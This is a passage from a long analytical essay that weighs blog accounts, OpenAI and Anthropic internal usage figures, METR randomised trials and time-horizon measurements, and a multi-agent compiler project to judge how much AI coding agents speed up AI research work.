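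The agreement among these accounts is weaker evidence than it seems, because the writers read each other. *November Inflection* (2026), by someone who had programmed for almost four decades, quotes Willison on the turning point, and *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*, by addyo, starts from Karpathy's 80 percent figure. James Russo, an engineering lead at the video company HeyGen, also doesn't fit the pattern. He wrote in August 2026 that he had not written code by hand for at least a year, so his change came before the November models.

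The accounts agree more about what people delegate. Both enthusiasts and sceptics hand over work that they can specify clearly and check easily, and most still decide for themselves what to build. People with nothing to sell divide the work in much the same way as Pachocki, and his commercial interest can't explain their choices.

Fewer tasks now seem to need a person, though. Willison told an audience in September 2026 that designing a fun game still did. Within a month he had asked Claude Opus 5.5 to make his game a lot more fun, and the model did so by playtesting and rebalancing it for twelve hours.

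None of this gives an average, because people choose whether to write about their work. Suppose that agents have transformed the work of 30 percent of researchers, and that 10 percent of those people publish an account of it, compared with 1 percent of everyone else. The share of published accounts that describe a transformation would be

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.01) ≈ 0.81

Four in five accounts would describe a transformation that fewer than one in three researchers had experienced. Nobody knows the real publishing rates, and some people write because they are disappointed, so we can't correct for the bias, even by adding more blog posts.

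Programmers who describe their own use of AI may not know how unusual it is. Stolovitz spends $3,000 a month and believes he uses AI "fairly typically", while the programmer with the board game paid for two $20 subscriptions and a little extra credit. Russo (2026), who has stopped writing code by hand, says in *Engineering Judgment Matters More Than Ever* that he doesn't personally know anyone who still does, but this is evidence about the people he knows, not programmers in general. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, said in early 2026 that it had written all of his code for more than two months. Of these programmers, he has the most obvious reason to advertise the change.

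Some people also use agents because they have to. In *The nature of my job has completely changed*, software developer Rach Smith (2026) says she produces code "orders of magnitude faster" but dislikes the work, which is now mostly writing requirements and reviewing. She feels unable to go back because colleagues with agents would outpace her. In a workplace like hers, everyone could stop typing code whether or not they wanted to.

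## What usage records from AI companies show

Pachocki said in March 2026 that nobody at OpenAI edits code all the time any more. Usage logs are a better test of that claim than personal accounts, because they include people who would never write a blog post about how they work. OpenAI published figures from its logs in September in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, and newer ones in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*.

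OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure, manage projects or support the work in other ways. Managers who rarely code may lower the figures, and infrastructure engineers who code all day may raise them. The logs also miss a small part of agent use because the tools keep changing.

### Agent hours and spending

By mid-August, the research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time, so agents ran for about 25 hours per human workday. Before June, including when Pachocki gave his interview, agents ran for less time in total than people worked.

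The 3.1 figure measures only how long agents run, although it may sound like three extra researchers for every person, as Jungco points out in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026). An agent that spends eight hours on a useless idea adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours fixing a bug, and the ratio would fall if a faster model did the same work in half the time. Agents can also run at night and at weekends. A single agent that never stopped would run for 168 hours a week, or 21 agent-workdays, which is 4.2 for each of its user's five workdays. Pachocki's weekend experiment could have added as many as six agent-workdays, whatever it produced. OpenAI nonetheless repeated the figure in a post about what its customers can get for their money.

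OpenAI also measures inference, the computing needed to run a trained model, and values it at the prices it charges outside developers. The median researcher's daily use rose from $0 in the first week of January to $601 in mid-August, according to a Korean summary, Park's *OpenAI, 자동화 연구 인턴 목표 달성 발표와 함께 공개한 사내 측정치* (2026). The January figure is surprising because OpenAI had reported in October 2025 that nearly all of its engineers used Codex. Holidays may explain some of it, and many people in the research organization aren't engineers. By January, Pachocki had been using GPT-5 for coding for about four months, so he seems to have changed his habits earlier than the typical member of his organization.

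A researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day, over eleven times the median. The top tenth of researchers (at least $7,000 each) therefore used more than twice as much in total as the bottom half (at most about $600 each). If running time is anywhere near as uneven, most people had far fewer than the average of 3.1 agent-workdays a day.

By October, median spending had reached $2,400 a day and average running time 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The heaviest users spent up to $23,000 a day, as Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Over two thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of four or more simultaneous agents, though OpenAI's count in the September report included subagents, which are agents started by other agents. Spending also depends on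 prices, so researchers who switch to a model that costs twice as much will spend twice as much for the same work.

Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, avoid the price problem by counting tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. They found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, compared with 13 times for the median employee in a legal role. They also found that Codex use within OpenAI was nearly universal. Most of the authors work for OpenAI, and the company paid two of the university researchers on the paper as contractors.

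Pachocki was right that his colleagues had taken up agents, although the heaviest use came after he spoke. His claim that nobody edits code all the time is harder to check, because none of these measures counts the hours people spend typing, and someone running four agents could still edit code by hand all afternoon.

### Experiments and requests for help

OpenAI's count of experiments is a closer measure of research output. OpenAI divides the number of experiments by the number of active experimenters, so people who run none shouldn't affect the result. The ratio rose through 2026 and in August was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, even though security restrictions affected some workloads in July and August.

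Pachocki doesn't say whether he tested more ideas or just spent less time coding the same number. Across OpenAI, people who ran experiments ran more of them as Codex spread. But OpenAI notes that its compute has also grown significantly since 2025, and researchers with more compute would run more experiments even if they wrote all their code by hand.

The experiments may also have become smaller. A five-minute test and a month-long training run each count as one experiment. The researchers whom Forethought interviewed said that most of the effort in small experiments goes into coding, so making coding easier should produce many more small experiments but only a few more large ones. OpenAI warns that the overall pace of research probably won't increase as much as measures like these.

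OpenAI also counts new posts per day in a main internal channel where researchers ask other teams for technical help. The daily count fell during 2026, and OpenAI knows of no other staffed channel that took over the questions. Attendance also fell at the office hours that several teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

The fall in requests on the help channel is modest but persuasive evidence that agents are helping researchers. Agents can increase running time, tokens and lines of code without helping anyone, but people stop asking for help mainly when they no longer need it or can get it elsewhere. Better documentation or more private messages between colleagues could also explain the fall. But researchers were using agents much more for technical help over the same months, so agents probably contributed to it.

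### How often agents succeed

To estimate how often agents do what researchers ask, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge a random 2 percent of conversations from January to July. The classifier compared each task's outcome with how long the task would have taken a person. OpenAI left out uncertain outcomes and graph points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Success rates generally rose over the period for tasks of several lengths.

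The November report gives the rate at which agents completed tasks without anyone stepping in. According to The Rundown AI, that rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 percent to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours.

The March figures make Pachocki's weekend look unusual. He described experiments that would have taken him a week to code, perhaps 40 hours, while his colleagues' agents were failing or needing help with 87 percent of tasks that would take a day or less. He may have given the agent new instructions during the weekend, or used a stronger model than most of his colleagues had. He may also be better at choosing tasks that suit an agent. But the most likely explanation is that some weekends went well and he described one of them.

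The trend also depends on which tasks researchers delegated, and that changed between March and October. For example, if agents always succeeded at 60 percent of bug fixes and 10 percent of everything else, an increase in bug fixes from 26 to 72 percent of tasks would double the overall success rate from 23 to 46 percent without any improvement in the models. A shift that large is unlikely, and OpenAI says researchers are delegating more complex work, which would lower the success rate. Still, some of the improvement could come from researchers learning what to ask for.

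A classifier's accuracy is also limited by the evidence it has. OpenAI used tasks for which it could find a real outcome, which is better than relying on the agent's own report. But plenty of research code runs without errors and gives a wrong answer, so a classifier could easily record the learning-rate experiment with the unconnected switch as a success.

Over the six months to July, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. If OpenAI counted successes the same way in both reports, agents must have completed more than twice as many of these tasks in total as they completed without help. For example, in a month when 13 percent succeeded without help, the total success rate would be above 26 percent.

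An intervention could be as small as typing "use the smaller dataset" or as large as spending an hour explaining why the agent's whole approach is wrong. Researchers might also intervene because they've changed their minds about what they want. But OpenAI interprets the records to mean that agents "still require significant human steering to be successful", especially on more complex tasks. This fits with Pachocki's refusal to let the model take charge, at least for the models that researchers were using up to July.

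The kind of task seems to matter as much as its length. According to Udinmwen, agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs trained models. A training run produces scores and error messages that an agent can check against expected results. Inference software has to be fast and correct for every request, and a change in one part can slow down another. This fits Pachocki's remark in April that progress in most programming is hard to judge.

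### The six phases of research work

OpenAI also sorted agents' output by the kind of work it was for, using Epoch AI's six phases of AI research. Here is how the learning-rate experiment would fit into them:

- **Decide:** choosing what to work on, what to continue and where to put people and compute. Someone judges that the learning rate is worth a day of work.
- **Design:** coming up with research ideas and writing engineering specifications. Someone proposes a slower schedule and plans three runs of each version.
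- **Build:** writing code and preparing datasets, in this case the twenty lines that change the schedule.
- **Run:** launching and monitoring training and evaluation runs, and looking after the hardware.
- **Analyze:** studying experiments and models. Someone notices that the average gain of 0.003 is smaller than the differences between runs of the same version.
- **Communicate:** sharing findings, feedback and decisions with colleagues.

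In January, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category of agents' output. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and the monitoring of runs. High-level planning was still a very small fraction of the output.

This is weaker support for Pachocki's limit than it looks, because OpenAI measured output in tokens, and planning needs very few of them. Suppose an agent writes a 500-token plan for an experiment and then 100,000 tokens of code, commands and error reports while carrying it out. Planning would be about 0.5 percent of its output, even though the agent had planned the whole experiment. Counting decisions and recording whether a person or an agent made each one would be much more informative.

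The figure also describes how researchers use agents, and they may do the planning themselves for reasons unrelated to the agents' ability. Many people become researchers because they like choosing the questions. Others may not have asked an agent for a plan since the spring, when the models were worse.

Interviews in the November report are better evidence. OpenAI's researchers criticized agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex had helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. Agents were evidently contributing to research design by the autumn, even though planning had made up only a small share of tokens in August.

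### The automated research intern

OpenAI said in its September report that, "according to our measurements", it had an automated research intern. The intern's tasks have to be well defined and a person has to direct the work, but some tasks should be long enough to take a skilled researcher "a few days".

The definition requires that agents can do such tasks but sets no minimum success rate, and it allows a person to define the task and give directions along the way. An agent could qualify even if it completed only one three-day task in five and a researcher corrected it each afternoon.

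The published evidence doesn't clearly cover tasks of that length. The longest tasks whose success OpenAI discusses would take a person four to eight hours, while "a few days" suggests roughly 16 to 32 hours of work. OpenAI presumably has more data than it published, but it didn't say which measurements showed that it had met the goal.

The November figures allow a rough guess. In October, the rate of success without help fell from 46 percent for two-to-four-hour tasks to 35 percent for tasks twice as long, so doubling the length multiplied the rate by about 0.76. Getting from four-to-eight-hour tasks to tasks of 16 to 32 hours takes two more doublings:

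35% × 0.76 × 0.76 ≈ 20%

The same calculation for March gives about 4 percent. Two points are too few to fit a curve reliably, and people don't choose at random which tasks of each length to delegate. But if roughly 20 percent is right, an agent would complete about one in five multi-day tasks by itself, and more with help. That would be useful to a researcher who checks the work, and it would meet OpenAI's definition.

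For the first half of 2026, Johnston and colleagues found a nearly tenfold rise in the share of individual Codex users who had submitted at least one request for work that would take a person more than eight hours. This is evidence of what users were willing to try, but not of how the attempts turned out.

OpenAI probably has an intern by its own definition, but it has not shown that the intern is reliable on the multi-day tasks that make the announcement impressive.

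### Anthropic's figures on its own staff

Anthropic publishes an estimate of how much of its code AI writes, which OpenAI's reports lack. According to *When AI builds itself*, a June report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its production codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. A widely shared post turned this share of code into a claim that 80 percent of the company's engineers had moved to agents, as State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* explains.

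Another Anthropic figure may be more relevant to research coding. The Decoder reports that the company's leadership estimates Claude writes more than 90 percent of all its code when scripts and experimental code are included. This is a managers' estimate rather than a count. Experiments probably use more AI-written code than products do because researchers throw away so much of the code they write for them.

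The share of code written by AI also doesn't show who made the decisions. If a programmer specifies every function in detail and rejects Claude's first four attempts before accepting the fifth, the merged code still counts as 100 percent Claude's. Pachocki could likewise be recorded as having written none of the code for a design he controlled completely.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures, including how much AI research and development AI itself performs. Claude led 26 percent of that work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February, The Rundown AI reports. Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic weights tasks by how long they would take people, and some of the ratings come from Claude.

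By May Claude was writing at least four fifths of Anthropic's production code, but in August it was still leading only about a quarter of research and development. That second share had risen quickly, from close to zero in February. People at Anthropic had Claude write most of their code long before they gave it whole tasks, which is roughly the order that Pachocki described.

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*. They said they used Claude in 60 percent of their work and were 50 percent more productive with it. They also said 27 percent of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise, so Pachocki may not be the only one running experiments he would never have had a week for.

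These numbers were rough because the questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, asked people to choose from bands such as 40 to 60 percent and to recall what share of their work had involved AI a year earlier. It also began by asking for their names, which might discourage employees from saying that the company's main product didn't help them much.

In a newer survey from March 2026, the median of 130 research staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's latest model, let them produce four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the real gain is a bit smaller. In the second quarter, its developers each produced eight times as much code as before coding agents, a figure the company calls "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". If the fourfold and eightfold figures were both exactly right, people would be producing twice as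 much code for each unit of useful work. Agents do tend to write long code, but staff were also estimating their own output and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

Success rates are harder to compare between the companies. Claude succeeded at 76 percent of the most complex and open-ended engineering problems in May, up 50 percentage points in six months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Five months later, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks. These figures don't show that Claude was far better, because OpenAI's excludes every task in which a person stepped in, and the companies chose and graded their tasks differently.

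Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, review about 11 weeks of internal data and interview staff, as Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as they had historically, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the increase. But METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so other researchers can't properly check how METR reached its conclusion.

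### Where logs and surveys agree

The logs match staff accounts most clearly on troubleshooting. People posted less in OpenAI's help channel, and employees say that agents are excellent at fixing research infrastructure. Anthropic gives a similar example, in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs and an engineer gave Claude a little background and access to the computers. Claude found an obscure debugging setting, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix in about two hours, compared with the two to three days this would normally have taken. In working hours, that is about eight to twelve times as fast, although Anthropic no doubt chose a favorable example.

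In both kinds of evidence, the big change also comes in 2026. The median OpenAI researcher's spending rose from nothing to $601 a day between January and August, while Anthropic staff estimated their own gain at 50 percent in August 2025 and fourfold the following March. Anthropic's two surveys asked different questions, so the exact increase means little, but its direction is consistent with the logs. It is also consistent with the accounts of programmers who date the change to the models released in November 2025.

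They agree much less about how large the gain is. In OpenAI's November report, the median of 101 people surveyed would hypothetically give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Suppose that they cared only about output and that 40 percent was the most they would give up. A team of ten would then be willing to become a team of six with agents, so each of the six would have to do the work of

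10 / 6 ≈ 1.7 people

That is a large gain for any tool, but it is far below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, and even further below 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher. People may have named a low number because they like their colleagues, or because they assumed they would keep older agents if they refused the trade. They may also have noticed that much of their agents' overnight work has little value.

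## What trials and timed tests show about time saved

Surveys and logs can't establish how much time agents save, because nobody did the same work without an agent for comparison. Pachocki didn't code his weekend experiment by hand either. In a randomised trial, people do a randomly chosen set of tasks with AI and the rest without it, so a difference in average time is good evidence of the AI's effect.

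### METR's 2025 trial

The best-known trial found that AI made expert programmers slower. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly worked on large open-source projects. On average, they had spent five years on their project, and it had 1.1 million lines of code. They listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each of the 246 tasks.

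When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They were also free to use no AI at all if they thought it wouldn't help. METR measured the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

A negative S would mean that AI saved time. The result was +19 percent, with a confidence interval from +2 to +39 percent.

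Earlier studies had mostly found gains. Some set artificial tasks that models have probably seen many times in training, such as writing a basic web server. Others counted lines of code or code changes. In METR's trial, the developers described each task before the coin flip, so AI couldn't improve the result by producing longer code or splitting the task into smaller pieces.

The developers misjudged the effect of AI even after the trial. They had expected it to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. A job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but they thought it had taken about 80, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. Outside experts also wrongly predicted savings, with economists expecting 39 percent and machine-learning researchers 38 percent.

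An error of that size can turn a small gain into a loss, but Pachocki described a large gain. If he overrated the agent by the same factor, a 3.5-fold gain in calendar time would shrink to about 2.4-fold. The same error would shrink the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March 2026 to 2.7-fold. Pachocki's error may have been bigger, because he wasn't at his desk watching the agent work, but the agent still saved time unless he overrated it by a factor of 3.5 or more.

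The trial is also a poor match for Pachocki's weekend, when he left the AI running on a long job. METR's developers worked alongside the AI and were asked to split up anything that would take more than two hours. The trial is more relevant to his earlier habits, because it ran from February to June 2025, when he was probably still typing everything in Vim. If he was anything like these developers, he lost no time by avoiding AI.

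Sixteen developers is a small sample, and they reported their own working times. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. They warned that many of the causes were specific to this setting and that later models might well speed up the same people.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR started a new trial in August 2025, as agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones supplied more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported that AI cut the returning developers' time by an estimated 18 percent, with an interval from a 38 percent saving to a 9 percent slowdown. For the new developers, the estimated saving was 4 percent, with an interval from a 15 percent saving to a 9 percent slowdown. Both intervals include zero, so the results are compatible with AI having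 no effect on either group's speed.

METR considers these numbers unreliable, mainly because people had become unwilling to give up AI. More developers than before said they wouldn't want to do half their work without it, even for $50 an hour. The original trial paid $150, so the lower pay may have contributed. Of the developers who did take part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

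Holding back a few tasks like that can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and two more that each take 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. Using AI for everything would cut the total from 56 hours to 20. But if the developer submitted only the first eight tasks, the trial would show no saving.

The tasks that developers held back are the ones most like Pachocki's weekend experiment. The trial therefore provides no evidence against his account. It doesn't support the account either, because the comparison of two hours with 20 is one developer's guess.

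The people who did take part had trouble recording their time, because they often worked on something else while an agent ran. If an agent runs for 50 minutes and its user spends ten more giving instructions and checking the result, the task has taken either ten minutes or an hour, depending on whether the agent's time counts. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR thought that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than it had a year before, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more.

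### Trials with a fixed task

Giving everyone the same task stops people from choosing favourable ones. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, did this with a research coding task. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that further trains an already trained model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, or Claude Fable 5, released in June. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

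This trial is the closest to Pachocki's kind of work, but everyone in it used AI. The 1.8-fold gain is for Fable 5, a June model, over Opus 4.6, a model from about the time of his interview. If Opus 4.6 already saved time compared with coding by hand, the total gain from Fable 5 would be larger. The trial also covered only one task, with an unusually clear measure of success.

In August 2025, Anthropic timed two teams on robot programming, one with Claude and one without AI. On the four tasks both teams finished, the team with Claude took 181 minutes and the other took 361. Claude Opus 4.7, a later model, did the same tasks alone in under ten minutes. With only one team on each side, the difference between the teams could easily have come from the people. The gap between 181 minutes and ten is harder to explain that way. Some of it comes from the newer model, but a person working with an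 agent also spends time reading, thinking and typing. Pachocki avoided most of that by leaving the agent alone for a weekend.

Agents working alone can also stop being useful after a while. In July, METR (2026) tested them on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that each further 1 percent improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR then ran several agents on the problem to find the budget at which people become better value than agents.

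The agents' work was worth between nothing and about $3,000, depending on the model. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains vanished when METR measured the final programs again. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements. At $150 an hour, $3,000 pays for 20 hours, or about half a week of an expert's labour on this problem. The conversion is rough because most of the agents' costs came from experiments rather than the models.

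METR's explanation is that an agent may be able to find only certain kinds of improvement. Running it a second time then won't double the gain, because it has already found most of what it can. An agent could therefore save Pachocki a week on one experiment without saving him ten weeks on the next ten, if those need ideas or techniques it lacks. But people had already spent years speeding up this program, and a new experiment usually has easier improvements left to find.

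### How METR measures a time horizon

METR also tests the length of tasks that an agent can complete on its own. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method.

METR first pays people with relevant expertise to do the tasks, and times them. A task's length is the average time of the successful attempts, or an estimate if nobody succeeded. The model then tries the same tasks, and METR records whether it succeeds. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, then relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task. One way to write the curve is

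p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the time horizon, and b controls how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and p is one half.

A ten-hour horizon refers to how long tasks took the people METR timed, and the model might finish such a task in 20 minutes. The model also can't be trusted with every shorter task. In the 2025 paper, the length of task that models completed 80 percent of the time was about a fifth of the 50 percent horizon, so a model with a ten-hour horizon would reach 80 percent only on tasks of about two hours. That ratio implies that b is about 0.86.

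### Twenty-seven hours and a forty-hour week

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Between 2019 and 2025, the doubling time was about seven months, according to METR (2026).

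A 40-hour week of coding is still longer than 27 hours. If the trend continues, the horizon will reach 40 hours in

log₂(40/27) × 3.6 ≈ 2.0 months

If the trend holds, models would complete 40-hour tasks half the time by around late January 2027. That is too unreliable for someone who wants to leave on Friday and be confident of a result on Monday. If the tasks models complete 80 percent of the time are still a fifth as long as those they complete half the time, 80 percent success on a 40-hour task would require 50 percent success on a 200-hour task. On the same trend, that would take about ten months longer.

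A model with a horizon below 40 hours can still complete some 40-hour tasks, though. On the curve with b at 0.86, a model with a 27-hour horizon has a 42 percent chance of completing one, so the best public models may already manage quite a few.

The trend is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But people differ greatly in speed, and if METR's timed experts were unusually fast or slow, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that also holds for the newest tasks, a measured horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours, and models may already have passed 40 hours.

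Doubling the time a task takes humans doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty for models either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly increased between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take 30. Getting from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than getting from 30-minute to five-hour tasks. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive, but it is only a weak argument against the recent trend, because difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time on longer tasks.

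### The models Pachocki could have used in March

The horizons were much shorter when Pachocki gave his interview. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's estimates for early 2026 as about 12.0 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.9 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Pachocki presumably used an OpenAI model, and GPT-5.2's 5.9 hours is about a seventh of a 40-hour week. He may have had a better model, such as GPT-5.3-Codex or one OpenAI had not released.

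Those estimates were shaky. In a note published on the same day as the interview, METR (2026) said it had recently fixed a statistical mistake, which lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. According to a progress report by METR (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculations had also taken people eight hours or less, so there was little direct evidence about longer ones.

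Even so, a horizon of 5.9 hours doesn't make Pachocki's story implausible, because his statement is true if he succeeded on only some weekends. The curve gives a model with that horizon a 16 percent chance of completing a 40-hour task unaided, and a model with a 12-hour horizon a 26 percent chance. These figures are rough because they extend the curve to tasks far longer than most of those used to fit it.

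Pachocki could also retry a failed task and correct the agent between attempts, neither of which the test allows. With a 16 percent chance of success each time, three independent attempts would give a 41 percent chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't fully independent, since an agent that misunderstands a task once will often misunderstand it again. Correcting the misunderstanding before the next attempt would help more than just repeating the task.

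Splitting the job into smaller pieces helps only if a person or a test checks each piece. A model with a 5.9-hour horizon would complete a four-hour piece about 58 percent of the time. If it did ten such pieces in a row with no checks, and failures were independent, the chance of all ten succeeding would be below 1 percent. If a reliable test caught each failure and the agent tried again, it would need about 1.7 attempts per piece, or 17 for the whole job. Automatic tests can do some of this checking at night, and Pachocki could do the rest by looking in on Saturday. Judging by OpenAI's logs, such interventions appear to have been common.

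His knowledge of the code would help him too. He could name the right files in his instructions, warn the agent about known problems and recognize a suspicious result quickly. But this knowledge also means he codes faster than a stranger would. If an expert who had never seen the code needed two weeks for what Pachocki could do in one, METR's method would count the job as 80 hours. That would make the agent's success more impressive, and less likely without his help.

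### What the tests leave out

Agents do worse on companies' own work than on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate how long a real work task can be for agents to complete it 80 percent of the time. Projections based on METR's chart were 33 times as long as the estimate for OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one for Google. These ratios may exaggerate the gap, because Naam inferred the METR figures from models' scores on a broader index of capabilities. But OpenAI's October figures alone imply that agents complete tasks of about two hours half the time, while METR's figure for the same success rate is 27 hours. Some of this gap exists because OpenAI's figures leave out every success in which a person stepped in.

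Large private codebases probably explain more of it. A company's research code depends on unwritten conventions, old decisions that only a few people remember, and systems that other teams keep changing. Timed tests leave most of this out because a newcomer has to be able to start them without weeks of preparation. METR's 2025 trial used projects with around a million lines of code, but they were public, and the models it tested are now badly out of date.

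Goals are also usually clearer in a test, because METR needs a way to score the answer. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that, in the November update, models did much worse on the few tasks that called for judgement. Even a clear scoring method can leave out things that programmers care about. In March 2026 METR looked at code that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. METR's *Notes* report that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests.

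Finally, a timed test ends when somebody accepts or scores the work, so it leaves out the time lost to errors that people find later. Suppose an agent saves 30 hours on each experiment, but one experiment in 20 contains an error that nobody notices until colleagues have spent 400 hours building on the result. The average loss is 20 hours per experiment, so the net saving is ten hours. If the error rate were one in ten, the average loss would be 40 hours, more than the agent saved. The test would record a saving of 30 hours in both cases. People make such errors by hand too, so only the additional ones count against the agent.

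## Whether models can design a large program or a research project

Pachocki said he would not let a model "design the whole thing", by which he could have meant a program or a research project. Models have performed rather differently at the two. His limit was about work that comes before a timed test, which starts only after somebody has chosen the task and decided how to score it. Planning makes up a small share of agents' output in OpenAI's usage logs, but this is little evidence about either kind of design because a plan takes so few tokens.

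### A compiler written by sixteen agents

Six weeks before Pachocki's interview came out, Anthropic published *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, in which Carlini describes how he set 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. The agents wrote this large program with nobody supervising the code. Carlini is a researcher at Anthropic, so he has an interest in the result, but he published the source code and lists its faults at length.

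The agents worked for two weeks, in nearly 2,000 sessions, and produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000, or about 20 cents a line. They generated 140 million tokens, or 1,400 for each line of the finished program, so most of their output must have been reasoning, commands and code that they later replaced. The compiler could build a working version of Linux for three families of processor, and it passed 99 percent of the tests in most of the standard test suites.

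Carlini made a few of the structural decisions himself. He wanted the compiler to be written from scratch, to be compatible with GCC, an established compiler, and to support several kinds of processor. He also specified the general form a program should take inside the compiler during optimization. He left the rest to the agents and put none of them in charge. Each agent picked what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem and created a small file to claim it, so that the others would work on something else. One agent had the job of merging duplicate code, and another criticized and reorganized the design.

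Pachocki said in April that somebody has to keep the whole project in view, but no agent had that job on this one. The standard structure of compilers probably helped. Textbooks have explained for decades how to divide a compiler into a part that reads the code, a part that improves it and a part that writes the instructions. The agents had no internet access, but Claude would have learned this in training. A program for a new kind of AI experiment often has no standard plan.

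Carlini's main contribution was the testing. He collected existing test suites, wrote scripts that tried to compile real open-source programs, and added tests when he noticed new kinds of mistakes. This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failures, because each agent could fix a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was one enormous job, so all the agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes.

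Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel with GCC and only a random selection of files with Claude's compiler. If the kernel then failed to run, the fault had to be in those files, and an agent could narrow it down further. This let the agents work on different bugs at the same time. Carlini, not the agents, made this decision about how to organize the work, which is the kind a technical lead makes. The method also depended on having a correct compiler to compare with, whereas a researcher who tries a new learning-rate schedule has no program that already gives the right answer.

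Carlini reports that towards the end, the agents' new features and bug fixes "frequently broke existing functionality" in the compiler, even after he introduced stricter automatic checks. He tried hard to remove the remaining limitations and mostly failed. For example, one piece of code needed to start Linux on ordinary PC processors has to fit into 32 kilobytes, but the agents' version took more than 60, so the compiler uses GCC for that step. The programs it compiles are also less efficient than the ones GCC produces with all its optimizations turned off.

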